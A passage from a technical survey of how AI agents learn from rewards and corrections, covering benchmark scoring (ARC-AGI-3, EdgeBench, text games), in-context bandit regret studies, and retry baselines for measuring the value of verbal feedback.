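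On WebShop, loops made up 36.7% of the actions of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 5.7% of the actions of one with 30 billion. *TIDE* concludes that larger models in a family loop less, but on FrozenLake, a grid puzzle, the larger Qwen model looped slightly more (37.7% against 32.0%). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly looped on AlfWorld, so something else must account for the difference in their pace. On WebShop, loops made up 9.2% of gpt-oss-120b's actions and 0.1% of GLM-4-32B's, so they may explain part of gpt-oss-120b's delay.

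The loop ratio detects when an agent repeats an action that has just failed, which is one clear way of ignoring feedback. It does not detect the same mistake made in new words, because *TIDE* compares states and actions by exact match in these text environments.

### Curves that cannot fall

The share of tasks solved so far can never fall, and neither can the best score so far. Suppose an agent scores 40 on its first attempt, receives a correction, and then scores 70, 30, 70 and 20. Its best-so-far curve is 40, 70, 70, 70, 70. The curve stays at 70 even though the agent returned to its old error twice.

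Whether this matters depends on what happens to the failed attempts. In *EdgeBench*, an agent submits successive versions of one piece of work, and a client could keep the best version and discard the rest. On one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Only 27 of them improved the best score by at least 0.1 points. The other 197 added almost no expense because a program graded them, but they would have accounted for most of the expense if a physicist had done the grading.

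Best-so-far curves can also rise without any learning, since the best of several tries tends to improve with the number of tries. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 20 text-based games whose rules an agent could not know from its training. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. An agent plays each game five or ten times, and each complete playthrough is an episode. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which for most games is the proven maximum.

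In one test, the researchers erased Claude Opus 5's memory after every episode. Its later episodes scored on average 5.1 points worse than its early ones. Its average score was 36.6, but its best score in each run averaged 53.4. A best-so-far curve would have climbed to that level even though the agent carried nothing over between episodes.

*EdgeBench* tests for this effect directly. On 17 tasks, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, and kept the best result of the six. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is evidence that the agent benefited from its accumulated work and experience. It does not measure the whole benefit of feedback, because the agent also received feedback during each two-hour run.

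### ARC-AGI-3 and the squared ratio

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark whose headline score depends partly on how an agent reaches its final result. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, launched it in March 2026 with 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out the controls, the rules and even the goal by acting. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one.

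For every level an agent completes, the foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the agent took, and squares the result. If the human baseline is 10 actions, the scores are:

| Agent's actions | Ratio | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The designers squared the ratio because they thought half credit for taking twice as many actions as a human was too generous. They adapted the idea from robot navigation, where a common score multiplies success by the efficiency of the robot's path. An incomplete level scores 0. Later levels count for more, so an agent that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 66.7% on that game.

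To limit costs, the foundation stops an agent on a level once it has taken five times the human number of actions. The third row of the table therefore illustrates the formula but cannot occur in an official run. The slowest completion that counts earns 0.04.

An action is a move that the agent submits to the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves. The score measures how much experience of the game the agent needs, regardless of how much computation it uses. All actions count equally, whether they are harmless experiments or moves that lose the level.

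The comparator is a person playing the game for the first time, which seems fair because that person also has to explore. But the squared ratio does not rank agents by regret. Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions on each of two equally weighted levels. One agent takes 10 and 30 actions, and another takes 20 and 20. Both take 20 more actions than the human, so they have the same regret, but the first scores 0.56 on average and the second scores 0.25. The squared ratio penalises the first few extra actions on a level heavily and later ones hardly at all. An overseer who minds every extra action equally would rate the two agents the same.

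### Revising the human baseline

The foundation tested about ten members of the public on each game. Originally, the baseline for a level was the number of actions the second-best player took. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports two faults in this scheme that emerged after people and programs had submitted nearly a million results on the public games.

One fault was that the baseline was so strict that a single unlucky guess could dominate the score. On at least one level, a player had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. The other fault was that no level could score more than 100%, so a player who fell short of the baseline on one level ended up below 100% overall, even after easily beating it on every other level.

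In 2026 the foundation replaced the second-best player with the median player and raised the cap on each level to 115%. It put the net effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems. That is a small change for a human player, but it is about as large as the best model's entire score at launch, which was 0.5%.

ARC Prize's rules as of November 2026 set the baseline for each level at the "upper median" of the people who completed it. If four people complete a level, the baseline is the third-fastest. Excluding people who never completed the level makes the baseline less typical on hard levels. Only two of 14 players finished one of the public games, so the baseline for its final level is the slower of those two. The paper's formula for the cap also conflicts slightly with the paper's text and the current rules, which both give 1.15 as the highest level score. The formula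 limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of 1.32.

### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On July 24, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the new Anthropic model scored 30.2%.

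OpenAI objected to the test conditions. A model needs a harness, the software that passes it each game frame and sends back its moves, and the harness also determines what the model remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of dropping them. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions.

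The foundation had reason to be wary of special harnesses, which can contain a lot of their designers' own problem-solving. In early tests on a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed on other public games. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. OpenAI's two settings are more general, since they affect the model's memory and contain no advice about the games.

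The foundation now publishes results for two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's best scores as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These come from different settings for how much the model reasons, and at the setting that produced the 99.9%, the model scored 54.8% with the standard harness. Its score on a benchmark of learning from experience thus depended heavily on how much of its experience it could keep.

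By November 2026, models from three companies had scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter, so the comparable score for GPT-6 Astra is 99.9%. Smaller models were still far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% in October.

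With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The foundation had expected AI systems to solve games eventually but to need far more actions than people. Instead, the results were close to all or nothing, because once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. If that holds widely, counting only completed levels would have ranked the strongest models in much the same order, although nobody could have known this without counting the actions.

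The score also no longer reflects improvements in efficiency. The squared ratio is capped at 1.15, so an agent earns the maximum for a level once it takes about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and gets no more for taking half as many. Researchers who want to compare the leading models' efficiency now have to use the action counts.

### Peak, average and improvement

Li and colleagues plot each episode's score, so their curves can fall. They summarise each curve with four measures. "Max" is the best score in a run, and "Mean" is the average over all episodes. "Learning Gain" is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few. "Learning Slope" is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores, in points per episode.

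| Player | Max | Mean | Learning Gain | Learning Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +5.88 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | +7.33 |

The mean is the summary closest to regret. Measured against the reference score, regret averages 39 points per episode for Opus 5.5 and about 49 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Yet Qwen has the highest gain and the steepest slope of these three models. Gain and slope favour an agent that starts badly, because it has more room to improve. In this case, an overseer who chose the agent with the largest improvement would get more bad episodes.

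*EdgeBench* reduces this problem by comparing models' learning speed on 18 tasks where their first attempts scored about the same. It measures each model's gain over two hours. By this measure, the learning speed of leading models doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026.

The human row shows that exploration lowers average scores. The best human players reached a higher peak than Opus 5.5, but their average was 7.5 points lower. In the games that repeated unchanged, people varied their actions more from one episode to the next than agents running Opus 5 did. After a drop in score, people beat all their earlier scores in the next episode 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The comparison favors people because the researchers selected the highest scorer out of 21 to 30 participants in each game. The average participant had a Max of 43.6 and a Mean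 of 31.2.

Curves also depend on whether the agent faces the same task again. For ten of the games, Li and colleagues compared ten episodes of one fixed version with ten in which the characters or layout changed but the rules did not. Among seven models in the same harness, Claude Sonnet 5 had the steepest slope on the fixed versions, at 4.90 points per episode. On the changing versions, its slope was 2.23, the second-lowest. Qwen 3.8 Max went from the lowest slope to the highest, although its figures cover only nine of the ten games. Some agents remembered which menu position had worked last time and kept choosing it after the menu changed. The curve for changing tasks is more relevant to an overseer whose corrections must carry over to new cases.

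### What the horizon does to a ranking

Prequential scoring, also known as test-then-learn, is another way to test whether lessons carry over. The evaluator scores the agent on each new task before letting it learn from the outcome. Every score therefore comes from a task the agent has not met before, though the agent can use what it learned from earlier ones. The statistician Philip Dawid coined the word "prequential" in 1984 from "predictive" and "sequential".

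Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, report first attempts of this kind as well as averages over five rounds through the same tasks. In their method, StepLearn, a second model writes a tentative lesson after an informative step. The agent can use the lesson immediately within the same task, but in later tasks only after the lesson's predictions have held up in other episodes.

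On 155 web-browsing tasks with a Qwen model, which method ranked higher depended on how many rounds were counted. The rival method EvoTest, which revises an agent's instructions between episodes, succeeded on 55.5% of first attempts and StepLearn on 54.8%, a difference of only one task. Over five rounds, StepLearn led by 57.8% to 55.6%, and in the fifth round by 5.8 percentage points. The later rounds repeat the same tasks, so some of StepLearn's improvement may come from remembering particular tasks.

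Success rates in this study also fell in some cases. A third method, Agent Workflow Memory, saves routines from successful episodes for reuse. With GPT-5-mini on AlfWorld, its success rate dropped from 62.7% in the first round to 53.7% in the fifth. A curve of tasks solved at least once would not have shown this drop, because such a curve can never fall. Zhao and colleagues also tested StepLearn without the safeguards that remove unhelpful lessons. It scored 81.3% in the fourth round and 67.9% in the fifth, with a five-round average of 76.4%. Neither the average alone nor the first four rounds would have revealed that drop.

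The benchmarks differ in both their horizons and what they plot:

| Source | Horizon | What the curve plots | Can it fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TIDE* | 15 to 60 turns within a task | Share of tasks solved so far | No |
| *EdgeBench* | 12 hours on a task | Best score so far | No |
| Li and colleagues | 5 or 10 episodes of a game | Score in each episode | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5 rounds through the same tasks | Success rate in each round | Yes |

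Models can keep the same ranking at different horizons. In *EdgeBench*, the five models rank the same at all six checkpoints from hour 2 to hour 12, with Claude Opus 4.8 first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro last. With 134 tasks, chance affects the averages less than it would in a small test. But GLM-5.1 cut GPT-5.4's lead from 3.7 points at hour 2 to 1.9 at hour 12, so a longer run might have reversed those two.

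## Do language models learn from reward within a session, and what does their regret show?

An agent's curve may rise during a session because the agent is learning or just because it gets lucky over many tries. Bandit problems make the two easier to separate, because the experimenter knows the best option and can calculate regret exactly. Most of these experiments give the model a number after each choice, and their results depend heavily on the length of the run and the names of the options.

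### How a model can learn with fixed weights

In-context reinforcement learning is learning from rewards that appear in the model's prompt. After each action, software adds the action and its reward to the prompt, which the model reads before choosing again. The model's weights don't change, so if its choices improve as this record grows, the improvement must come from the record.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Michael Laskin and colleagues. Laskin's method, Algorithm Distillation, trained a network on the learning histories of other reinforcement-learning programs. To predict the next action in such a history, the network had to predict how a learner improves. The trained network then improved on new tasks with its weights fixed, even on bandit problems whose best options were the opposite of those in training.

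In 2023 Jonathan Lee and colleagues introduced Decision-Pretrained Transformers, together with an argument about their regret:

1. The trainers draw a problem at random, record some actions and rewards, and train a network to predict the problem's best action from the record.
2. A perfect predictor would give each action the probability, in light of the record, that it is the best one.
3. Choosing an action at random with those probabilities is Thompson sampling, also known as posterior sampling. This is a standard bandit algorithm with a proven regret bound.

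The bound therefore also applies to the network if it predicts perfectly and new problems resemble the training problems. Nobody trains ordinary language models on records labelled with the best action, so the argument does not apply to them.

### The option that never gets another try

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary models explore anyway. In its main problem, a model chooses among five buttons for 100 rounds. One button gives a point with probability 0.6, and each of the other four gives a point with probability 0.4. The researchers tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many prompts.

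Their main measure is the suffix failure, a run in which the model never chooses the best option again after a certain round, here the 50th. Such a model is stuck, because it can't discover that an option is best without trying it. Its regret grows by 0.2 in every remaining round.

The table shows some of the results. The researchers rescaled the reward so that an agent that always chose the best button would average 1, and one that never chose it would average 0. "Greedy" is an algorithm that tries each button once and then always picks the one with the highest average reward so far.

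| Agent | Median reward | Runs with a suffix failure |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% |
| GPT-4, asked for probabilities instead of a choice | 0.33 | 0% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 0.47 | 0% |

GPT-4 with the basic prompt earned a higher median reward than both standard algorithms, even though it got stuck in half its runs. This is partly because luck typically moves the total reward by about 5 points in 100 rounds, while always choosing the best button earns, on average, only 20 points more than never choosing it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could afford only ten GPT-4 runs per prompt, too few to average out the luck.

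The other reason is that 100 rounds are too few for a good explorer to benefit from what it learns. GPT-4 tended to either find the best button quickly and stay with it or hardly ever choose it. Suppose an agent always chooses the best button in half its runs and never in the other half. Its average is 0.5, about the same as that of Thompson sampling, which is still trying all the buttons at this stage. Only Thompson sampling improves in a longer run. When the researchers extended the test to 500 rounds, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had suffix failures in over 60% of runs and earned far less than the standard algorithms.

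A model can also avoid suffix failures without learning. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for probabilities, it kept choosing all five buttons about equally often, so it neither abandoned nor favoured the best one. The only prompt that avoided both problems hinted that the model should explore, gave it each button's average reward, and told it to reason step by step. In a longer test with 40 runs, replacing the averages with the raw record raised the rate of suffix failures from 3% to 12%.

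Small models could still get stuck on worse options in 2026. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B for 500 rounds on a problem where the worst possible regret was 100. With no randomness in its output, the model had an average regret of 90 and suffix failures in 18 of 20 runs. A model that always chose the best option in two runs and never chose it in the other 18 would get the same figures. Greedy's regret was 49 and Thompson sampling's was 26. Without training the model, the researchers reduced its regret to 29 by having it propose several actions and choosing among them more randomly early in the run.

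### Losses that change from round to round

The buttons' odds stay the same throughout a run, but Park and colleagues studied losses that change. In their main tests, they showed the model the loss of every action, chosen or not, after each round, so it did not need to explore. The model chose between two actions, usually for 25 rounds, and the researchers measured its regret against the single action that would have had the lowest total loss.

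Park and colleagues devised two tests for no-regret behaviour in such short records. One counts how often regret per round falls from one round to the next. If rises and falls were equally likely, 18 or more falls out of 24 would occur only about 1% of the time. The other fits regret to a power of the number of rounds. An exponent below 1 suggests that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. GPT-4 passed both tests on random losses and on losses that followed a steady trend or a wave, with exponents between 0.35 and 0.65.

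An agent can pass both tests without being a no-regret learner. For example, an agent that starts out 10 points behind the comparator and falls another point behind every round has a regret of t + 10 after t rounds. Its regret per round keeps falling, and the exponent fitted over 25 rounds is well below 1, but its regret per round never drops below one point. GPT-4o's exponent on one kind of random loss was 0.47 over 100 rounds and 0.85 over 500. The longer run used running totals instead of the full record, which may explain part of the increase.

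GPT-4 failed on two sequences that the researchers designed to be difficult. In one, the action with the lower loss switched every round, with some noise, so copying the previous round's winner was always wrong. In the other, the researchers waited for GPT-4 to give its probabilities, then assigned a loss of 10 points to the action it favoured and none to the other. An agent that puts all its probability on one action each round loses 250 points over 25 rounds. Choosing the better single action every round would lose at most 125, so the agent's regret is at least 125. An agent can reduce its loss by dividing its probability more evenly.

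GPT-4's exponents on these sequences were 1.96 and 1.13, which is good evidence of a weakness. The trend test adds little to that evidence, because follow-the-regularised-leader, an algorithm with a proven regret bound, also failed the test on both sequences. GPT-4 did well when the losses alternated without noise. It spotted the pattern and beat every fixed action, so its regret was negative.

Park and colleagues also propose a training objective, the regret-loss. The trainer runs a model on random sequences of losses, calculates its regret on each, and adjusts the weights to reduce it, emphasising the sequences where regret is highest. No one has to label the right actions. They proved that, under certain conditions, the best solution for a very simple one-layer network is equivalent to follow-the-regularised-leader. Small networks trained this way had exponents of 0.75 or less on the two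 difficult sequences. It is not yet known whether the method would work for a full-size language model.

### Reading the record and deciding what to try

A bandit run tests both whether a model can work out which option looks best so far and whether it can decide when to try another. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested these abilities separately. To test the first, they gave models a finished record of rewards for five options and asked which had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially when the record was long or the averages were close. GPT-5-mini was right every time. The models in the 2024 experiments therefore struggled partly with simple arithmetic, which newer models can do.

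Using a record is harder when the best option depends on the situation, as it does with most office rules. In one of Harris and Slivkins's puzzles, each action's reward depended on the objects in a room. Linear regression, a basic statistical method, chose the best action 70% of the time, even though the true relationship was not linear. GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.2 both did clearly worse. Running code can help with such calculations. On a puzzle that used only numbers, GPT-4 with a Python interpreter did better than GPT-5.2 without one.

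None of these bandit studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' text games. The best models clearly improved from episode to episode, but we can't tell from those scores how often the models give up on a good option too early.

### Lower regret from greedier choices

Training can reduce regret while making suffix failures more common. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on bandit problems with five options. Some models learned from worked examples of UCB calculations. Others learned by reinforcement learning, one version of which rewarded each choice that matched UCB's. The training runs lasted 50 rounds and the tests lasted 300. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

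| Agent | Average reward | Rounds on the best option | Runs that never chose it after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on UCB examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

The model that learned to match UCB chose the best option more often than UCB did. But it also abandoned that option in six of 64 runs (9.4%), compared with three of 64 (4.7%) for UCB. With so few runs, that difference could easily be chance.

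The model's written reasoning is stronger evidence that it had become greedier. UCB's margin for an option is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln t/N}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $N$ is the number of times it has tried that option. The margin grows while the option goes untried, so UCB eventually returns to it. In 98% of its reasoning, the trained model used $\sqrt{\ln(N+1)/N}$ instead. This margin stays the same until the model tries the option again, so the model may never return to it.

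Chen and colleagues suggest that the change happens because UCB nearly always picks the option with the highest average late in a run, so a model can earn most of the reward for imitation by doing the same. Someone who runs thousands of short sessions might still prefer the trained model for its higher average, but an early suffix failure in a single long session would lose a lot of reward.

### When the name gives the answer away

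Standard bandit algorithms use only rewards, but a language model also reads the options' names. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, measured how much the names matter. Their agents chose among three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the main results the rewards had no noise, so trying each option once was enough to find the best one.

The options were named with either random strings or the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading version, the researchers swapped "Highest" and "Lowest". The table gives normalised regret, which is 0 for an agent that always chooses the best option and 1 for one that always chooses the worst. UCB, which ignores names, had a normalised regret of 0.15.

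| Model | Random names | Helpful labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Qwen3-32B chose the option called "Highest" from the start, so its regret of zero is not evidence of learning. With the labels swapped, the same habit produced a regret of 0.79, even though the rewards contradicted the labels. Regret therefore partly measures how well the task fits the model's prior assumptions. The results with random names are the best guide to how well the model learns from reward.

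Gemini usually explored about as well as UCB, but misleading names could hurt its performance. In a clothing recommendation task where the names described the items, its regret was 0.07 with helpful names and 0.56 with misleading ones. Austin and colleagues suggest that it may rely more on prior beliefs as tasks get harder. They ran each condition only ten times, so small differences between models mean little, but the largest effects are too big to dismiss as noise.

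Subtracting 100 from every reward also changed the models' behavior, even though it leaves the regret of each choice unchanged. The models explored much more when the average rewards were −25, −50 and −75, apparently because they treated negative rewards as a sign of failure.

A model's prior beliefs are often useful. Harris and Slivkins had models suggest a short list of candidates from a very large set, such as possible titles for a scientific abstract, and let a bandit algorithm choose among them. These lists worked much better than lists made without a language model. Prior beliefs cause trouble when the overseer's rules go against convention, for example if the name of a firm's product suggests the wrong tax rate.

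### Rewards for open-ended tasks

Song and colleagues applied in-context reinforcement learning to puzzles and writing, where the model can give any answer. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. After each attempt, the same model, with a different prompt, rated every step from 0 to 3, and the software added the attempt and its ratings to the next prompt. The instructions alternated between trying something new and giving the best answer in light of the earlier ratings.

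The model solved 90% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 49% when it made 50 separate attempts without seeing the earlier ones. More tries alone cannot explain the difference. When the researchers withheld the ratings and asked only for a different answer each time, the model did much worse than with ratings.

The model itself produced the ratings in this test, so it was learning to use its own judgement, without outside information. Two other tests supplied that information. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science, the environment gave the rewards, and after enough attempts GPT-4.1 mini scored about 20% higher than with rival methods. In the other test, a model tried to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training, and each attempt was scored for similarity to the real text. Its scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while those from repeated sampling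 soon levelled off.

Song and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that their method beat its rivals in every setting. For example, on AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 80.0% of the problems with their method and 83.3% with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own answers in words.

### Regret within a line of reasoning

A model can also waste effort before it gives any answer. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, measure this waste as regret. They divide a model's written reasoning into segments, for example at words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". At the end of each segment they can stop the model and make it answer. Let $J_j$ be its chance of being right after $j$ segments, and $J_j^*$ the best chance that any suitably trained version could have with the same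 budget. Over $k$ stopping points, the regret is the expected value of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\left(J_j^*-J_j\right)$$

Suppose the comparator is always right, and one model's chances of being right at four successive stopping points are 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Its regret is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. Another model, with chances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, has a regret of 2.5. Both have the same chance at the end, so ordinary training, which rewards only a correct final answer, does not favour the model that improves sooner.

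Qu and colleagues could not train a model to minimise this regret directly, because nobody knows the best achievable chance of being right. Their method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, instead adds a progress bonus equal to how much each segment of reasoning changes the model's chance of being right. Adding up the bonuses over a whole line of reasoning would cancel the intermediate values, leaving only the last chance minus the first. The method therefore judges segments from starting points that an earlier version of the model wrote, so that it can credit each segment for its own contribution.

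The researchers trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 54.5 | 44.9 |
| Reward for the final answer | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| Final answer plus progress bonus | 55.9 | 47.1 |

The paper correctly describes these gains as two to three times as large as those from ordinary training, but the extra improvement is only about one percentage point. The savings in computation are larger. The new version matched the original R1-Distill model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME with about a fifth as many tokens, and was 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as a model given ordinary training. Simply penalising long answers reduced DeepScaleR's accuracy to 50.8%.

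Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues also used regret as a training signal, but in bandit problems, where the trainer knows the best option and can calculate the regret of each choice exactly. Replacing the ordinary reward with one based on regret left the average reward at 1.01 and raised the share of rounds on the best option only from 79.8% to 81.1%. Qu and colleagues left open how best to estimate progress and whether their method justifies the extra computation in training. Their version of regret measures wasted thinking, and no overseer intervenes while the model works, so a low value shows that a model reaches its answers efficiently but not that it responds well to correction.

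### From rewards to an overseer's corrections

An agent makes fewer unavoidable mistakes when feedback is fuller, so bandit regret probably overstates how many mistakes it would make if an overseer told it the right answer. Suffix failures occur because the agent learns nothing about the options it ignores, and an overseer who names the best option solves that problem. Park and colleagues' main experiments are closer to this situation, since the model was shown the loss each action would have produced. The bandit results apply more directly to an overseer who gives only a mark out of ten.

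The effect of prior beliefs is more likely to carry over to learning from correction, because corrections matter most when the agent would otherwise have done something else. Austin and colleagues tested something close to a spoken correction by adding a prompt warning that the names might be misleading. The warning usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, but the size of the effect varied widely between models and tasks. It was a general caution given in advance, so a specific correction after a mistake might work better.

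Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a model may respond more readily to a sentence than to a number. Song and colleagues compared numerical rewards with written feedback, but the model wrote that feedback itself. To find out how much the form of a correction matters, researchers would have to give the same agent the same outside information, once as a number and once as a sentence.

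## Do agents use verbal corrections, or do they only try again?

An agent that fails twice, receives two corrections and then succeeds may have used the corrections, or it may just have needed a third attempt. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent try, it has a 65% chance of solving it within ten tries without learning anything. Each extra attempt also gives the agent more computation and another chance to fix a formatting slip that the grader counted as an error. A success rate that rises over corrected attempts is therefore weak evidence that the corrections helped.

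To separate these effects, an evaluator needs a retry baseline, in which the same agent gets the same number of attempts but no informative feedback. The feedback-specific gain is the improvement with corrections minus the improvement in the retry baseline. If $a_k$ is the share of tasks that the agent has solved within $k$ attempts, the feedback-specific gain over $K$ attempts is

$$\left(a_K^{\text{corrected}}-a_1^{\text{corrected}}\right)-\left(a_K^{\text{retry}}-a_1^{\text{retry}}\right)$$

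### Starting afresh or revising a failure

The size of this gain depends on what the agent sees when it tries again. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small code-writing models 378 short programming tasks, with up to eight retries on each task they failed. In one condition, the model received the original task again without its failed program. In the other three, it also saw the failed program, with either a notice saying only that it was wrong, the test results, or the test results and an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before retrying. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by three Qwen models, labelled by their number of parameters.

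| Condition | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Retries from a fresh start | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and bare notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Test results and written diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Test results seem to add 12.2 points to the smallest model's score compared with its first attempt alone, but the model scores 6.1 points lower with them than with retries from a fresh start. Test results did not help measurably more than the bare notice at any model size.

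Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that were shown their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started from scratch. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar effect in small agents that call software tools. Once a failed call and its error message were in the transcript, all six models became more likely to write the same call again. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the transcript, regardless of the error message's content.

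Corrections can be compared with two retry baselines, a fresh start and a bare "try again". Comparing with a fresh start tests whether correcting the agent works better than wiping its memory and rerunning it. Comparing with a bare "try again" isolates the effect of the correction's content, because the agent sees its failed attempt in both cases. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) uses a stricter control, a placebo message with the same format as the real feedback but with its contents shuffled.

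### Thirteen models as students and teachers

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured feedback-specific gains for thirteen open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Each model served as both student and teacher, making 169 pairs on each of four task sets. The student attempts a problem and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the teacher points out the most important mistake without giving the final answer, and the student tries again, up to ten attempts in all. The teacher does not see the right answer, but in programming and grid puzzles it sees the checking program's report.

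In the retry baseline, the student receives only an instruction to revise its solution and produce a corrected one. That wording implies the solution was wrong, so the baseline already includes the lowest grade of feedback. In a third condition, the student writes its own feedback. The table shows the students' average gain in percentage points from the first attempt to the tenth.

| Task set | No feedback | Own feedback | Best teacher | Feedback-specific gain with best teacher |
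|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 16.2 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 17.3 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 10.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 | 11.5 |

About half of the improvement with the best teacher would have happened without any teacher. The other half probably slightly overestimates what a good teacher adds, because the researchers picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results on the same problems. The grid-puzzle row is the least reliable because Gemma4-31B solved about 10% of those puzzles on its first attempt in the baseline and over 50% in the other conditions, even though no student receives feedback before its first attempt.

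A model's own feedback helps only a little on average, but its effect varies widely. On Omni-MATH, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's gain from 24.6 to 53.1 points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 14.3 to 6.6.

Teachers helped more when they knew something the student did not. In a separate test with four Gemma models on the language puzzles, giving the teacher the right answer raised the share of puzzles solved within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. It made little difference in mathematics. An overseer who knows the firm's own rules is much like a teacher who has the answer, so the main results may understate how much such an overseer could help.

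### First attempts and recovery

Cupiał and colleagues conclude that solving a problem on the first attempt and improving from feedback are different abilities. Their main example compares GPT-OSS-120B with Gemma4-31B. The first three rows below are averages over all teachers on the Codeforces problems, and the last three come from the comparison with the retry baseline.

| Codeforces | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma4-31B |
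|---|---|---|
| Solved at first attempt (%) | 68.3 | 57.5 |
| Solved within ten attempts (%) | 81.2 | 91.1 |
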